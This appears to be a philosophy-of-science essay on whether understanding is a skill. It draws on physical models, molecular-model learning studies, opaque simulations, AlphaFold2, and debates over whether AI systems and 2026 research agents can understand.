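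A representationalist who doubts that skill is understanding can say that skill matters only because it leads to true claims about the target. A radical artifactualist can't explain the value of models this way, so has more reason to treat the skill itself as the achievement. But the radical view has trouble accounting for the towing tank, and Knuuttila's more moderate view is compatible with either account of why skill matters.

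Neither view shows that the skill isn't propositional. Two players of the number game might both know that 8, 5 and 2 add up to 15, but one pictures the square and sees the threat at once, while the other overlooks it and loses. Intellectualists and followers of Ryle could agree completely about what the square represents and how useful it is, and still disagree about whether the winner knew the same fact in a more practical way or had a separate ability.

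## Learning by handling physical models

Knuuttila argues that people learn from models largely by manipulating them. If so, physical models should provide some of the best evidence of this, because we can watch people handle them. It is harder to tell how much people learn this way, and whether any of it is more than knowledge of facts.

### Cardboard bases and a metal helix

By early 1953, Francis Crick and James Watson in Cambridge knew that DNA molecules are long chains of sugars and phosphates, and that each sugar carries one of four flat groups of atoms called bases. Adenine and guanine are large, while thymine and cytosine are small. X-ray photographs from King's College London, where Rosalind Franklin worked, were evidence of a helix that repeats every 34 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). Erwin Chargaff had found that DNA contains as much adenine as thymine,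 and as much guanine as cytosine. But Watson and Crick couldn't see how to fit two chains with irregular sequences of bases into a regular helix. Two large bases side by side would push the chains apart, and two small ones would leave a gap.

Watson recalls in his memoir *The Double Helix* (1968) that he first drew the bases on paper and decided that each one paired with its own kind. The next day Jerry Donohue, a crystallographer who shared an office with Watson and Crick, told him that the forms of guanine and thymine he had copied from a textbook were wrong, with a hydrogen atom in the wrong place. Crick added that in Watson's scheme the chain would turn by only 18 degrees from one base to the next. He had been fiddling with models of the backbone and believed that this was impossible, whereas an angle of 30 to 40 degrees worked well.

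The workshop hadn't finished the metal bases Watson had ordered, so he spent the afternoon cutting accurate shapes out of stiff cardboard. The next morning he cleared his desk and began sliding them together. Four bases make only ten kinds of pair, but two pieces can meet at many angles. After trying like with like again, he noticed that adenine joined to thymine had the same shape as guanine joined to cytosine. If these are the only pairs, the bases can come in any order along a chain without distorting the helix. The pairing also explained Chargaff's results and suggested how genes are copied, since the sequence of one chain fixes the sequence of the other.

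The cardboard cutouts only partly explain Watson's success, because he had changed two things since his failed attempt. He had replaced his drawings with cutouts, and the textbook's forms with Donohue's. Donohue's correction was a proposition, which Watson accepted largely on Donohue's authority, and without it he might have spent weeks rearranging the cutouts. Crick later said that Watson found the answer "not by logic but serendipity", according to the Exploratorium. The cutouts let Watson try many arrangements quickly and see at a glance whether two outlines matched, but the match was a fact about shapes that anyone could check with a compass and ruler.

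Watson and Crick used the metal model for a different purpose, to show that at least one helix of this kind was possible without forcing any atoms too close together. Watson took about an hour to arrange the pieces, and Crick then checked them alone, because only one person can easily handle such a model at a time. They knew that every distance could look acceptable even if the whole structure was impossible, so they spent the next few days with a plumb line and a measuring stick, working out the position of each atom in one repeating unit. The chemist Linus Pauling had published a rival model with three chains before his collaborator could measure it accurately, and several of its atoms turned out to be too close together. Building the metal model took skill, but the result was again a proposition, which Watson and Crick published in about 900 words.

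### An economy made of water

The Phillips machine uses water flowing through pipes and tanks to represent money flowing through an economy. The economists Bill Phillips, in London, and Walter Newlyn, in Leeds, introduced a prototype in 1949, according to Nautilus' *The Rube Goldberg Machine That Mastered Keynesian Economics*. Enginuity's *A Wonderful Thing is a Phillips Machine* traces the pump to the landing gear of a Lancaster bomber. The user opens or closes valves that represent factors such as taxes and government spending, and watches the pink water rise or fall.

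Suppose households spend 80 percent of any extra income, and the government permanently raises its spending by £100 million a year. That money becomes income for someone, who spends £80 million of it, which becomes income for someone else, and so on. Total income is higher by £100 million after the first round, £180 million after the second and £244 million after the third. The increase eventually reaches £100 million/(1 − 0.8), or £500 million. Economists who followed John Maynard Keynes often compared only the beginning and the end of this process. Someone using the machine can watch what happens in between and change another valve before the water settles.

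Phillips used the machine at a London seminar in 1949 to explain the theories of Keynes and his critic Dennis Robertson. Keynes held that interest rates depend on the stock of money and how much of it people want to hold. Robertson held that they depend on the flow of funds into and out of lending. In the machine, the interest rate depends on the level of water in a tank, which rises or falls with the difference between inflow and outflow. Anyone watching the tank could see that the two theories might describe the same process.

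The same point fits into a short equation, in which the rate of change of a stock equals the inflow minus the outflow. So the water wasn't indispensable, though economists had been arguing about stocks and flows in words since the 1930s. In Nautilus, the Cambridge engineer Allan McRobie describes the machine as an analog computer that solves Keynes's equations, and adds that he can't say whether those equations describe reality well. According to Enginuity, the machine predicted the national economy to within 4 percent, but the figure makes more sense as a measure of how accurately the water solves the equations. A user who becomes very good at running the machine has learned how an economy would behave if the equations were true.

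### Artificial arteries

In the third case, part of the model is alive. Nersessian (2005), in *Model-based Reasoning in Distributed Cognitive Systems*, describes a bioengineering laboratory that was trying to grow artificial blood vessels. The researchers made small tubes, called constructs, and seeded them with the kind of cells that line an artery. They also built a flow loop, which forces liquid over the constructs to imitate the drag of flowing blood.

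To use the flow loop, researchers had to cut each tube open and lay it flat in a chamber. They argued that this hardly mattered, because a cell is so small that an artery's wall is practically flat beneath it. A rough calculation supports them. The wall of an artery 4 millimetres wide curves away from flat by only about 0.025 micrometres beneath a cell 20 micrometres long, which is roughly a thousandth of the cell's length.

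For a wide, shallow chamber, physicists can calculate the drag on each unit of the wall's area:

τ = 6μQ/(wh²)

Here μ is the liquid's viscosity, Q is the volume that flows through each second, and w and h are the chamber's width and height. Halving the height makes the drag four times as strong. But the researchers couldn't use this formula to predict how living cells would respond to the drag, so they had to run the liquid over real cells to find out.

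They next planned to test whether constructs already exposed to such forces would be less likely to cause blood clots. They proposed to divert a little blood from a baboon through a construct outside its body. This required a tube, so they first had to redesign the flow loop to hold uncut constructs. Nersessian describes the plan but not its outcome, so the case illustrates how the researchers hoped to learn from the device better than it illustrates what they learned.

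Watson could discover only what followed from the shapes he had cut out, and an economist using the Phillips machine could discover only what followed from how Phillips had connected the tanks. The cells, however, could behave in ways that did not follow from anything the researchers had assumed. The researchers still had to decide how far a result applied. Nersessian notes that conclusions about how the cells responded applied at least approximately to blood vessels in general, but conclusions about a construct's strength applied only to that construct, because its strength came from an artificial collagen scaffold.

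### Can a device bear knowledge?

People in the laboratory described their work as "putting a thought into the bench top". The philosopher Davis Baird takes this idea almost literally in *Thing Knowledge* (2004), arguing that a working device can itself bear knowledge, even if no one has expressed that knowledge in a theory.

One of Baird's main examples is the electric motor that Michael Faraday built in 1821. A wire hangs beside a magnet, with the lower end of the wire in a cup of mercury. When a current passes through the wire, it circles the magnet. Faraday sent small ready-made versions to other scientists, who could then see the effect without having his skill at producing it or agreeing with him about its cause. The motor went on working even as theories of the effect changed. Baird concludes that the motor itself contained knowledge, and that working reliably is to a device what truth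 is to a theory.

The obvious objection is that knowledge needs a knower. Karl Popper, whose work Baird draws on, thought that a book of logarithms contains knowledge even if a computer printed it and nobody ever reads it. But we could just as well say that the book contains information, which a reader could turn into knowledge. A tree's rings also contain information about its age, though the tree has no knowledge of it. Working reliably isn't enough to make something a bearer of knowledge either, since a heart pumps blood reliably without bearing any knowledge of pumping.

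Baird can reply that a motor, unlike a heart, works because somebody made it work. But this reply relies on a knower, the motor's maker. The TEA laser is a harder case. Its builders could get the length of an important wire right by copying a working model. If the first builder had also got it right by accident, the laser would have had the correct length before anyone knew that it mattered. A follower of Baird will say that the laser already bore this knowledge. It seems simpler to say that nobody knew it yet, but that people could find it out by examining the laser. Nersessian holds that a whole system of people and devices can draw inferences, but even she allows that the system might need to include a human being to do so.

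Much of this dispute is about the word "knowledge", since both sides agree that people can learn things from Faraday's motor that he hadn't written down. If Baird is right, some knowledge isn't propositional, because a motor has no beliefs. But we still wouldn't know what a motor's owner understands, because someone can own one without learning anything from it.

### Moving things in order to think

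Watson moved his cardboard bases to find out where they should go. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, call this sort of thing an epistemic action, meaning a physical action whose main function is to make thinking easier, faster or more reliable. Putting a key in your shoe so that you won't forget it is another example. They contrast it with pragmatic action, which brings a person physically closer to a goal. (This use of "pragmatic" has nothing to do with pragmatic understanding.)

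They studied the video game Tetris, in which pieces made of four squares fall from the top of the screen and the player tries to pack them into complete rows. The player can turn a piece by 90 degrees, move it sideways or drop it. If players decided where a piece should go before touching it, a piece with four possible orientations would need 1.5 turns on average. Players turned such pieces more often than this, and sometimes started before they could have known where to put them.

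Kirsh and Maglio explain the extra moves as epistemic actions:

- **Turning a piece to identify it.** At first only the bottom of a piece is visible. By turning it, a player can see its whole shape 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner.
- **Turning a piece to see whether it fits.** A player can turn a piece on the screen in as little as 100 milliseconds. Kirsh and Maglio estimate that turning it in the imagination takes 800 to 1,200.
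- **Moving a piece to the wall and back.** Players did this before about 1 percent of drops, apparently to count the columns. The best players usually dropped pieces from about 16 squares up, but from about 20 when they had first gone to the wall. The higher the piece, the harder it is to judge its column by eye.

The estimate for imagined turns is rough. It comes from a pilot study in which three players judged whether two shapes matched, so it probably includes the time they took to look at the shapes and press a button. The early turns are better evidence. Players were more likely to turn a partly hidden piece when neither its visible part nor its column was enough to identify it. Yet none of the players interviewed reported noticing that different pieces appear in different columns. They were using information that they couldn't state, which makes this a small but well-documented example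 of tacit knowledge.

Maglio and Kirsh's later paper, *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, reported that players undo a larger proportion of their moves as they improve. *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise* (Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray, 2011) found the opposite. It analysed 173 games by 59 people, most of them recorded at tournaments, and used five criteria to identify moves that might be epistemic. On every criterion, the best players made few such moves. On the two most generous criteria, the moves were more common among players slightly better than the weakest, then declined as skill increased further. Destefano and colleagues suspect that the earlier research included only fairly weak players.

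Their version of the game showed each piece in full from the start, so players had no reason to turn a piece just to identify it. Their study also couldn't distinguish a player who was checking a column from one who had changed her mind. But if they are right about the general trend, experts come to do mentally what they once did by hand. Handling an object might then help people acquire an ability they can later use without it.

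### Chemistry students and molecular models

Experiments on chemistry students tested this more directly. Chemists draw the same molecule in several ways. One kind of diagram shows it from the side, with wedges for bonds that point towards the viewer and dashes for bonds that point away. A second kind shows it end-on, with one carbon atom hidden behind another. Students often have to convert one kind of diagram into another, and if they get the arrangement in space wrong, they draw a different compound.

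*Promoting Representational Competence with Molecular Models in Organic Chemistry* (Stull, Gainer and colleagues, 2017) summarizes seven studies of this task. The participants were undergraduates who were taking or had taken organic chemistry. All of them first read a description of the diagrams, and some had a ball-and-stick model of each molecule.

In the first study, the researchers put a model within reach of each of 30 students and said nothing about using it. Fifty-three percent never used it, and only one used it every time. The students who did best tended to turn the model until it matched the view they had to draw, usually before or while drawing.

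In the second study, the researchers encouraged 32 students to use models and gave none to another 32. The group with models scored 0.56 standard deviations higher. A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, and psychologists usually call a difference of 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. But only the 13 students who turned the model to the required view on at least half of the problems benefited. The other 19 did no better than students without models. The third study had a similar pattern, although the overall difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. *Models as Feedback* (Padalkar and Hegarty, 2014) reports that students without models got about 25 percent of the drawings right, and those who used models got between 45 and 66 percent.

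These figures don't prove that turning the model caused the improvement, because the students chose whether to turn it. Perhaps those who understood the diagrams better were also more likely to see what the model was for. Padalkar and Hegarty therefore gave 30 students a task that made them use the models. After drawing a diagram, each student had to turn a model to match the drawing, which was possible only if the drawing was correct. On later problems, with models still available, these students averaged 82 percent, far better than a control group.

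In another experiment, the researchers told one group of 25 which of their drawings were wrong, while a second group of 25 practised matching models to diagrams without feedback. Only the group that practised with models did significantly better than the control group.

Students can read part of the answer from a model in front of them, so the most informative tests are those given after the researchers took the models away. In the last two studies, some students checked their work against hand-held models and others against virtual models on a screen, while a control group received only spoken feedback. The table shows by how many standard deviations the students trained with models outscored the control group.

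| Test | First experiment (105 students) | Second experiment (104 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Same day, with models | 1.81 | 1.39 |
| Same day, models removed | 0.72 | No significant difference |
| Seven days later, without models | 0.54 | 0.49 |

Much of the advantage disappeared when the models were removed, but some lasted for at least a week. The second experiment, oddly, found a difference after seven days but not on the first day, so the size of the lasting benefit is uncertain.

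### Physical and virtual models

Hand-held and virtual models worked about equally well in two experiments. In the first, students turned the virtual model with a mouse and keyboard, so their hand movements were quite unlike the model's. In the second, they turned a hand-held controller and saw the model move in the same way in three dimensions. The closer match between their hand movements and what they saw made no clear difference.

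This is evidence against the idea that students need to feel a molecule's shape by touch, but it isn't conclusive. With about 35 students in each group, an experiment would miss a real difference of half a standard deviation about half the time.

*Feel it to learn it!*, a review of learning materials that students can touch, describes a trial with 209 engineering students that compared physical and virtual versions of a structural kit. The students learned about equally well from both, though the physical version motivated them more. *The impact of 3D printed vs. 3D virtual congenital heart models* (2025) reports no significant difference in what patients and families learned from printed and virtual heart models. Both groups knew more after seeing a model than after seeing a flat picture, but everyone saw the picture first and answered the same questions twice, so some of the improvement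 may have come from practice.

Physical models seem to help students learn anatomy. *Crafting of physical exhibits by undergraduate medical students* cites a meta-analysis of eight studies in which students learned and remembered more from physical models than from other teaching methods. It also cites research by Wainman and colleagues, who found physical models better than flat images on a computer and attributed this to touch and to seeing depth with two eyes. If seeing depth explains most of the difference, a display that reproduces depth well could provide most of the benefit without anything to touch.

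### Memory, information or skill

There are at least three possible explanations for the chemistry students' improvement. A model might reduce the load on memory, because students no longer have to keep an imagined molecule in mind while they turn it. It might give them better information about how the atoms are arranged. Or they might acquire a skill by handling it. Only the third explanation gives much support to the view that understanding is partly non-propositional. A notebook also relieves memory, and a better photograph also provides better information, but neither gives us a reason to think that people learn anything other than facts from it.

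A lighter load on memory explains well why students did better while they had the models. It also fits the finding that, in the second and third studies, students' ability to turn shapes in their heads no longer predicted their scores once the researchers accounted for their use of the models. It explains less well why the advantage lasted a week after the models were gone. Stull and colleagues suggest that students whose memory is less burdened can put more effort into learning, which is plausible but leaves open what they learn.

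Students who had a model but didn't turn it gained nothing, so better information can't come just from having the model in view. But turning a model also reveals new information, as turning a Tetris piece does. Beier and Rau (2022), in *Embodied Learning with Physical and Virtual Manipulatives*, discuss a related explanation, that handling an object helps when it draws attention to the feature that matters. Watson's cutouts had little to look at except their outlines, which were the feature that mattered.

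If the students acquired a skill, it was probably mental rather than manual, because those who used a keyboard did as well as those who held the model. They may have learned to work out how a molecule would look from another side, which would explain why they could still do it a week later, with diagrams of molecules and no models. That kind of skill also fits the fact that most of the students without models got most of their drawings wrong, even though all the students had read how the diagrams work. The students who got them wrong resemble Ryle's bad chess player, who can recite every maxim but can't apply them.

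An intellectualist can reply that the students learned further facts by turning the models, such as which bonds end up on the left when you look at a molecule from the other end. The experiments don't rule this out, because students learned from the spoken feedback only whether they were right, and the best written instructions could give them much more information. To separate the explanations, researchers could let one group turn the models, show a second group recordings of exactly those turns, and give a third group detailed written rules and the same amount of practice. If all three did equally well a week later on molecules they had never seen, handling would be only one of several ways to gain the same ability. If the first group did best, they would have gained something by turning the models themselves that they couldn't get by watching or reading. Intellectualists who accept Pavese's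 account could still call this knowledge of a fact that the students had learned to think of in a practical way.

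## Understanding through simulations and machine-learned models

A student who turns a ball-and-stick molecule can see every part of it, but someone who runs a computer simulation mostly sees the result. Millions or billions of small steps lie between the equations and the result, and nobody could check them by hand. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a computation epistemically opaque if its users can't follow or survey its steps.

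If understanding requires following an explanation, opaque models might improve scientists' predictions without improving their understanding. But if skill is a kind of understanding, scientists might gain understanding even from a model whose workings they can't follow.

### What opacity prevents

The pendulum formula isn't opaque. Anyone can use it to calculate when a pendulum will finish its thousandth swing without working through the first 999. In *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence*, Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues (2024) borrow Stephen Wolfram's term "computationally irreducible" for processes whose outcome can only be found by simulating them. If many processes in living things are like this, biologists can't avoid long computations by searching harder for a formula.

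Machine-learned models are also opaque because nobody chose any of the numbers in them for a reason. In a simulation, scientists write equations meant to describe the target. For a machine-learned model, they write a general procedure, and a computer adjusts the numbers, often millions or billions of them, until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples. Reading those numbers one by one therefore reveals very little.

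Computer simulations can pose a problem for explanatory understanding because an explanation has to connect what does the explaining with what it explains. *Surprised by a Nanowire* (Lenhard 2005) discusses Humphreys's 2004 argument that traditional models help us understand because we can divide the path from input to output into steps and accept each one. Someone who feeds physical laws into a computer and reads off the result knows only the input and the output. She may know that the laws explain the result without knowing how.

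Pragmatic understanding doesn't depend on the path in the same way. Cyclists stay upright without knowing the rule that relates speed to steering, and a scientist can likewise become good at getting reliable results from a model she can't follow. Opacity is still a problem, because on Stuart's definition her skill has to be robust. If she doesn't know why a model works, she will find it hard to tell in advance where it will stop working. For instance, a drug may act differently on cells in a dish than in a living animal, so a model trained on data from dishes may fail in the cases doctors need it for.

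People can also get an explanation out of an opaque computation if they can make sense of the result in some other way. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, give an example from chemistry. A computer search for stable forms of ammonia (NH₃) at very high pressure turned up a crystal made of alternating layers of NH₄ and NH₂, where chemists had expected densely packed NH₃. They recognized this as an ordinary reaction between an acid and a base, in which one molecule passes a hydrogen nucleus to another:

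2NH₃ → NH₄⁺ + NH₂⁻

Chemists can now apply the idea to matter at high pressure without running a simulation. They did not need to follow the search, because they could understand its result.

### A gold wire that nobody expected

Lenhard's main example is harder to explain in this way. In 1990 the physicist Uzi Landman and his colleagues published simulations of a nickel tip approaching a flat sheet of gold. They used a method called molecular dynamics:

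1. The computer stores the position and velocity of every atom.
2. It calculates the force on each atom from the atoms around it.
3. It moves each atom a very short way, as Newton's laws of motion require.
4. It returns to step 2 and repeats the process.

Each step is easy, but a computer simulating 5,000 atoms in steps of three femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second) would have to make about 1.7 billion updates to the atoms' positions to cover one nanosecond.

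When the simulated tip came close enough, gold atoms jumped across the gap and stuck to the nickel. When Landman's group pulled the tip away, the gold stretched into a wire a few atoms thick. Landman was amazed, because "gold is not supposed to do this". The laws governing the atoms were well known, so the surprise was about what followed from them. According to Lenhard, physicists confirmed the prediction some years later with an atomic force microscope, which measures the forces between a sharp tip and a surface.

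Lenhard argues that a "complexity barrier" separates the laws of quantum mechanics from the wire's behaviour. Nobody can extrapolate from the basic equation to the behaviour of thousands of gold atoms. The simulation doesn't remove the barrier, because it contains much more than the laws. Programmers have to approximate the laws, turn them into code and adjust several parameters together until the whole model behaves sensibly. They accept the model because of its overall behaviour, so they can't justify it step by step, even though the program consists of modules.

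Scientists can vary the simulation and watch what happens. Landman also simulated long lubricant molecules squeezed between two sliding surfaces. The molecules formed orderly layers, which increased the friction. Landman's group then made the gap between the surfaces widen and narrow slightly as they slid, which broke up the layers and reduced the friction. Lenhard calls what scientists gain this way "understanding by control". They learn how to intervene, and they find rules for designing things, without insight into why the rules work.

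This almost reverses an idea that the physicist Richard Feynman took from Paul Dirac, who said he understood an equation if he could figure out what its solutions were like without solving it. De Regt's test of intelligibility is very similar. In Lenhard's cases, scientists develop a feeling for the consequences because a computer has repeatedly solved the equations for them. Lenhard describes this as becoming acquainted with the model and learning to find one's way around in it. This sounds like knowledge by acquaintance, but it lets scientists anticipate the model's behaviour, which is a skill, so the case doesn't separate acquaintance from skill any better than Hommen's did.

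The two examples don't quite support the word "control". Landman's group could control a simulated tip and simulated gold in 1990, and later reduced friction in a simulated lubricant. To control the real systems, someone has to find out whether the same interventions work on them. Lenhard recognizes this and calls validity a major problem, especially where simulation is almost the only way to investigate.

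A better example is density functional theory, a method that replaces the many interacting electrons in a material with their average density. Part of the central equation has no known exact form, so chemists adjust it by numerical experiment. Lenhard credits the method with helping engineers use an obscure magnetic effect to build much smaller working hard disks within a few years.

Lenhard also seems to exaggerate how little the nanowire simulation explained. In their 1990 paper, Landman and his colleagues attributed the jump to a mechanical instability. As the surfaces approach each other, the attraction between them eventually grows faster than the stiffness of the gold can resist, and the gold gives way. This is the kind of qualitative explanation de Regt has in mind, and the group reached it by examining the simulation's output, even though nobody can survey all 1.7 billion updates.

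### Simulating a dish of neurons

In a case studied by Chandrasekharan and Nersessian, engineers went from controlling a simulation to controlling its target, a network of living rat neurons grown in a dish. Electrodes in the dish let them stimulate the neurons and record their signals. The engineers wanted the network to learn, but the neurons kept firing in bursts that swept across the whole dish. At first they regarded the bursts as noise and tried to suppress them.

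One of the engineers built a simulated dish instead. He wrote a program with simplified neurons and connections, based largely on published findings about how neurons behave, and adjusted it until it produced bursts like the real ones. He also built a visualization that showed activity moving across the whole network, whereas the laboratory's usual display showed the signal from each electrode separately. He and his colleagues noticed similar patterns recurring in the visualization, and the bursts began to look less like noise and more like something they could use.

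To describe the patterns they introduced a new concept, the centre of activity. It is an average of the electrodes' positions in which each electrode counts in proportion to the number of signals it picks up:

C = Σnᵢrᵢ/Σnᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of signals at electrode i, and rᵢ is that electrode's position. If an electrode at position 2 picks up 30 signals and one at position 6 picks up 10, the centre of activity is (30 × 2 + 10 × 6)/40, or 3. During a burst the centre moves, and its path gives the burst a recognizable shape. The engineers also calculated such paths for living networks in dishes and used them to choose patterns of stimulation that trained the networks to steer a simulated animal in a chosen direction.

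It is puzzling that concepts developed for a program should work on living cells. Chandrasekharan and Nersessian explain this by the process of building the model. The builder re-creates the network's behaviour part by part, as well as describing it, and so sees how it emerges over time from the parts' interactions. They call the result an "enactive" model. Because the model is generic rather than a copy of one particular dish, it and the real dish come to belong to a single class, and what works on one can work on the other.

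This account explains how someone can become familiar with an opaque model. The engineer couldn't follow every signal in his simulated network, just as Landman couldn't follow every atom. But he had chosen the parts, seen what went wrong when he changed them, and watched the network run many times. A colleague who received the finished program would have had the same code without that experience.

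Still, the case doesn't show that building the simulation was necessary. The simulation gave the engineers much more information than the electrodes did, since they could record every simulated neuron. A colleague who had only watched the visualization might have noticed the same patterns. Once the engineers had noticed them, they put their finding into a formula that anyone can apply. Familiarity seems to have mattered most for the discovery. It wasn't enough to show that the patterns were real, as Barbara McClintock's imaginary pairs of spots illustrate, and the evidence for that came from living neurons.

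### Designing models that learn

People who build machine-learned models don't put the parts together in this way, because the computer sets most of the numbers. Kieval and Westerblad argue that these builders still have pragmatic understanding, which doesn't require being able to explain how the finished model works. In their view, it consists of methodological principles, learned through experience, for designing a model that picks up patterns that will hold for new data.

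Their case study is AlphaFold2, a program from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks, the amino acids. One design choice rests on a fact about triangles. If amino acid A is 4 units from B, and B is 5 units from C, then A can't be more than 9 units from C. The designers therefore built the network to revise its estimate of each distance using the other two sides of the triangle. Lawrence and colleagues describe the related principle that networks often do better when their design lets them discard irrelevant information, such as the direction a protein faces, which doesn't affect its shape.

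Designers can know why such choices are likely to help, because the rule about triangles is true of all proteins, even if they don't know what the trained network does with them. They can explain many of their choices, though not how the billions of calculations in the trained model produce a particular shape. So the example supports the claim that pragmatic understanding doesn't need a full explanation, but not the stronger claim that it needs none.

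According to Stuart, Kieval also argues that we usually can't plausibly use such models as scientific representations, so we should judge them as tools, by how well they serve their purpose. AlphaFold2 seems to be a counterexample. Its output represents a protein at least as clearly as the parser's labels represent the words in a text, since biologists can compare the predicted shape with the measured one.

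The evidence is mixed on whether the numbers inside a network represent anything. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues describe a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could recover the state of the board from the network's internal activity. Another system, trained on taxi routes, predicted routes well, but its predictions implied a street map with streets that couldn't exist.

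### AI as a tool and as a collaborator

Stuart distinguishes three roles for AI in science: tool, collaborator and agent. They resemble the three that Krenn and colleagues proposed earlier, in which a computer serves as a microscope for things that experiments can't reach, as a source of inspiration, or as an agent that itself understands something. As of 2022, Krenn and colleagues had found no example of the last.

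AI can be a tool that extends scientists' senses, for example by sharpening an image of a black hole, or their ability to act, for example by running a robot that carries out experiments. Scientists have to learn to use such tools, and Stuart holds that this learning gives them pragmatic understanding of the tool. If they can then use the tool to achieve something with the target, they also gain pragmatic understanding of the target, but only derivatively.

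This seems right for an experienced user. A biologist who has worked with AlphaFold2 for years may know which parts of a predicted shape to distrust, and how to change a sequence to test an idea about the protein. But Stuart's claim that any laboratory that uses AlphaFold has some pragmatic understanding of protein folding is too generous. Someone can paste in a sequence and receive a shape without being able to do anything else with it. And because AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape, not how it gets there, even a very skilled user may have little understanding of the folding.

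Calling AI a collaborator normally suggests shared intentions, which Stuart thinks AI lacks. Stuart therefore adopts a looser sense from Khosrowi, Finn and Clark, who assign credit by criteria that include how much difference a contribution made, whether someone else had already supplied it, how original it was, and how much effort and leadership went into it. An AI system can do well on some of these and badly on others. As a collaborator in this looser sense, it can add to a research group's abilities, while the people in the group supply the responsibility that, for Stuart, turns ability into skill.

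A group can become more capable in this way while its members understand less of what it does. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that science must preserve human understanding even if AI systems become better at producing reliable knowledge. This includes the ability to explain claims and methods, and to challenge claims and reject them if necessary. Somebody has to check whether the systems are reliable, and a check that relies wholly on the same systems provides little assurance. Besides skill at getting answers from a model, a scientist would need some skill at telling when the answers are wrong, which is harder if the model is opaque.

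### Stuart's argument against AI understanding

Stuart denies that AI systems can have pragmatic understanding themselves. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To have pragmatic understanding, an agent must be responsible for having gained its skills.
2. To be responsible, an agent must be aware of the consequences of its actions and have control over them.
3. Controlling an action requires acting intentionally, from purposes, reasons or desires, which are mental states about the external world.
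4. Current and near-future AI systems have no such states. They are sets of rules for handling symbols, and nothing connects the symbols to real things. AlphaFold isn't aware of what a protein is.
5. So these systems don't have pragmatic understanding.

Stuart argues that AI systems also lack explanatory and objectual understanding wherever these depend on skill, as they often do in science. In Stuart's view, AI systems may have remarkable abilities, as does a slime mould that finds the shortest path to its food, but they don't have skills, because skills, unlike abilities, can't be programmed.

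The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which Stuart doesn't defend at length. Stuart calls it controversial and adopts it as the majority view among philosophers of AI. The works cited for that view date from 2007 to 2020, so they don't show what philosophers think of more recent systems. The remark about programming also fits machine-learned models badly. AlphaFold's ability comes from training on examples, which is at least somewhat like practice, whereas a calculator adds because someone programmed it to.

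### Testing understanding by behaviour

Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. De Regt is one of them, and their proposal extends his view that understanding involves being able to use a theory. They hold that we can determine how well an agent understands a phenomenon by assessing how far it meets three conditions:

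- it has a sufficiently complete representation of the phenomenon;
- it can generate explanations of the phenomenon that are internally consistent and fit the evidence;
- it can draw a broad range of relevant and correct conclusions about what would happen if things were different.

They would test these conditions with three kinds of question. For the pendulum, an examiner might ask what its period depends on, why a long pendulum swings more slowly than a short one, and what would happen to the period on the Moon. The memorizer could probably answer the first question but not much else. The reasoner could work out that the period would be about two and a half times as long on the Moon, because gravity there is about a sixth as strong.

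Barman and colleagues point out that teachers use exams to assess students' understanding, without inspecting the mechanisms in their heads. Critics who say that language models merely guess the next word assume that understanding requires mechanisms like ours, and it isn't clear why it should. Barman and colleagues also think that an agent needs only some autonomy, interaction with its surroundings and adaptability, not intentions.

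They also criticize a test suggested by Krenn and colleagues, in which a machine teaches a scientific theory to a human student. A referee then questions both of them separately. If the referee can't tell the quality of their explanations apart, the machine counts as having understood the theory. But a machine that understands could fail because its student is slow, and one that doesn't could pass if its student ends up equally wrong. Barman and colleagues would test the student before and after the lesson, and test the teacher separately. In November 2025 de Regt was still exploring how to measure understanding in people and machines by a common standard, according to Middlebrooks, in *Does AI understand what it produces?*

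Stuart objects that the first condition requires representations, which AI systems may not have, and that behavioural tests may not reveal whether they do. This objection has some force against the wording, which fits poorly with a theory that is supposed to be about abilities. But Barman and colleagues test the condition by whether the agent can supply correct information, so they could drop the word "representation" without changing the test. Stuart's main objection, that passing the test shows ability and not skill, again concerns responsibility.

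Chen and colleagues offer a useful way to sort out this dispute by distinguishing what understanding consists in from what is merely evidence of it. They imagine two systems that predict how far an object will fall in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements. EQUATION calculates the distance from the formula d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83 percent of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76 percent. Someone who thinks that understanding consists in test performance should say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better, which is hard to believe.

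Barman and colleagues can avoid this result because their third condition requires conclusions about new circumstances. If an examiner asks about a time that isn't in the table, LOOK-UP has no answer. But then, even if understanding is this wider ability, the score on any particular test is only evidence of it. The evidence is weak if the system has already been given the questions, or if its developers have optimized it for the test. Barman and colleagues recommend keeping the answers off the internet for this reason.

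Stuart's requirement is different because it concerns how an agent acquired its abilities. Chen and colleagues also discuss requirements about a system's history, but they focus mostly on whether the system has had the right contact with what it is supposed to understand. They imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. A second patient, also called Alex, is so similar that talking to her would have left the system in exactly the same state. It seems natural to say that the system understands only the Alex it has met. This intuition is plausible for people, but less so for pendulums. Two physicists who could answer all the same questions about pendulums would understand them equally well, even if they had studied different ones.

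### Research agents in late 2026

AlphaFold is a convenient example for Stuart because it takes a sequence and returns a shape. AI research agents do more: they receive a task, write and run code, look at the results, and try something else if the code fails. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work.

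These agents make Stuart's fourth premise harder to accept as it stands. Rules aren't agents, but the candidate for understanding is the running system, with its tools and its record of what it has done so far. People's nerve cells obey laws too, and we don't conclude that people can't act. Stuart also allows that an action may count as intentional if we can plausibly reconstruct it as arising from a purpose. If an agent detects that a computation is failing, finds the faulty setting and corrects it, that reconstruction is at least plausible.

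The claim that nothing connects an AI system's symbols to real things is also weaker for these agents. Chen and colleagues note that systems which use external tools have direct contact with the world. For example, an agent monitoring a training run, the long computation that produces a new model, receives signals from the run itself, not just descriptions of it. It can also see what happens after it intervenes, much as the engineers could with their dish of neurons.

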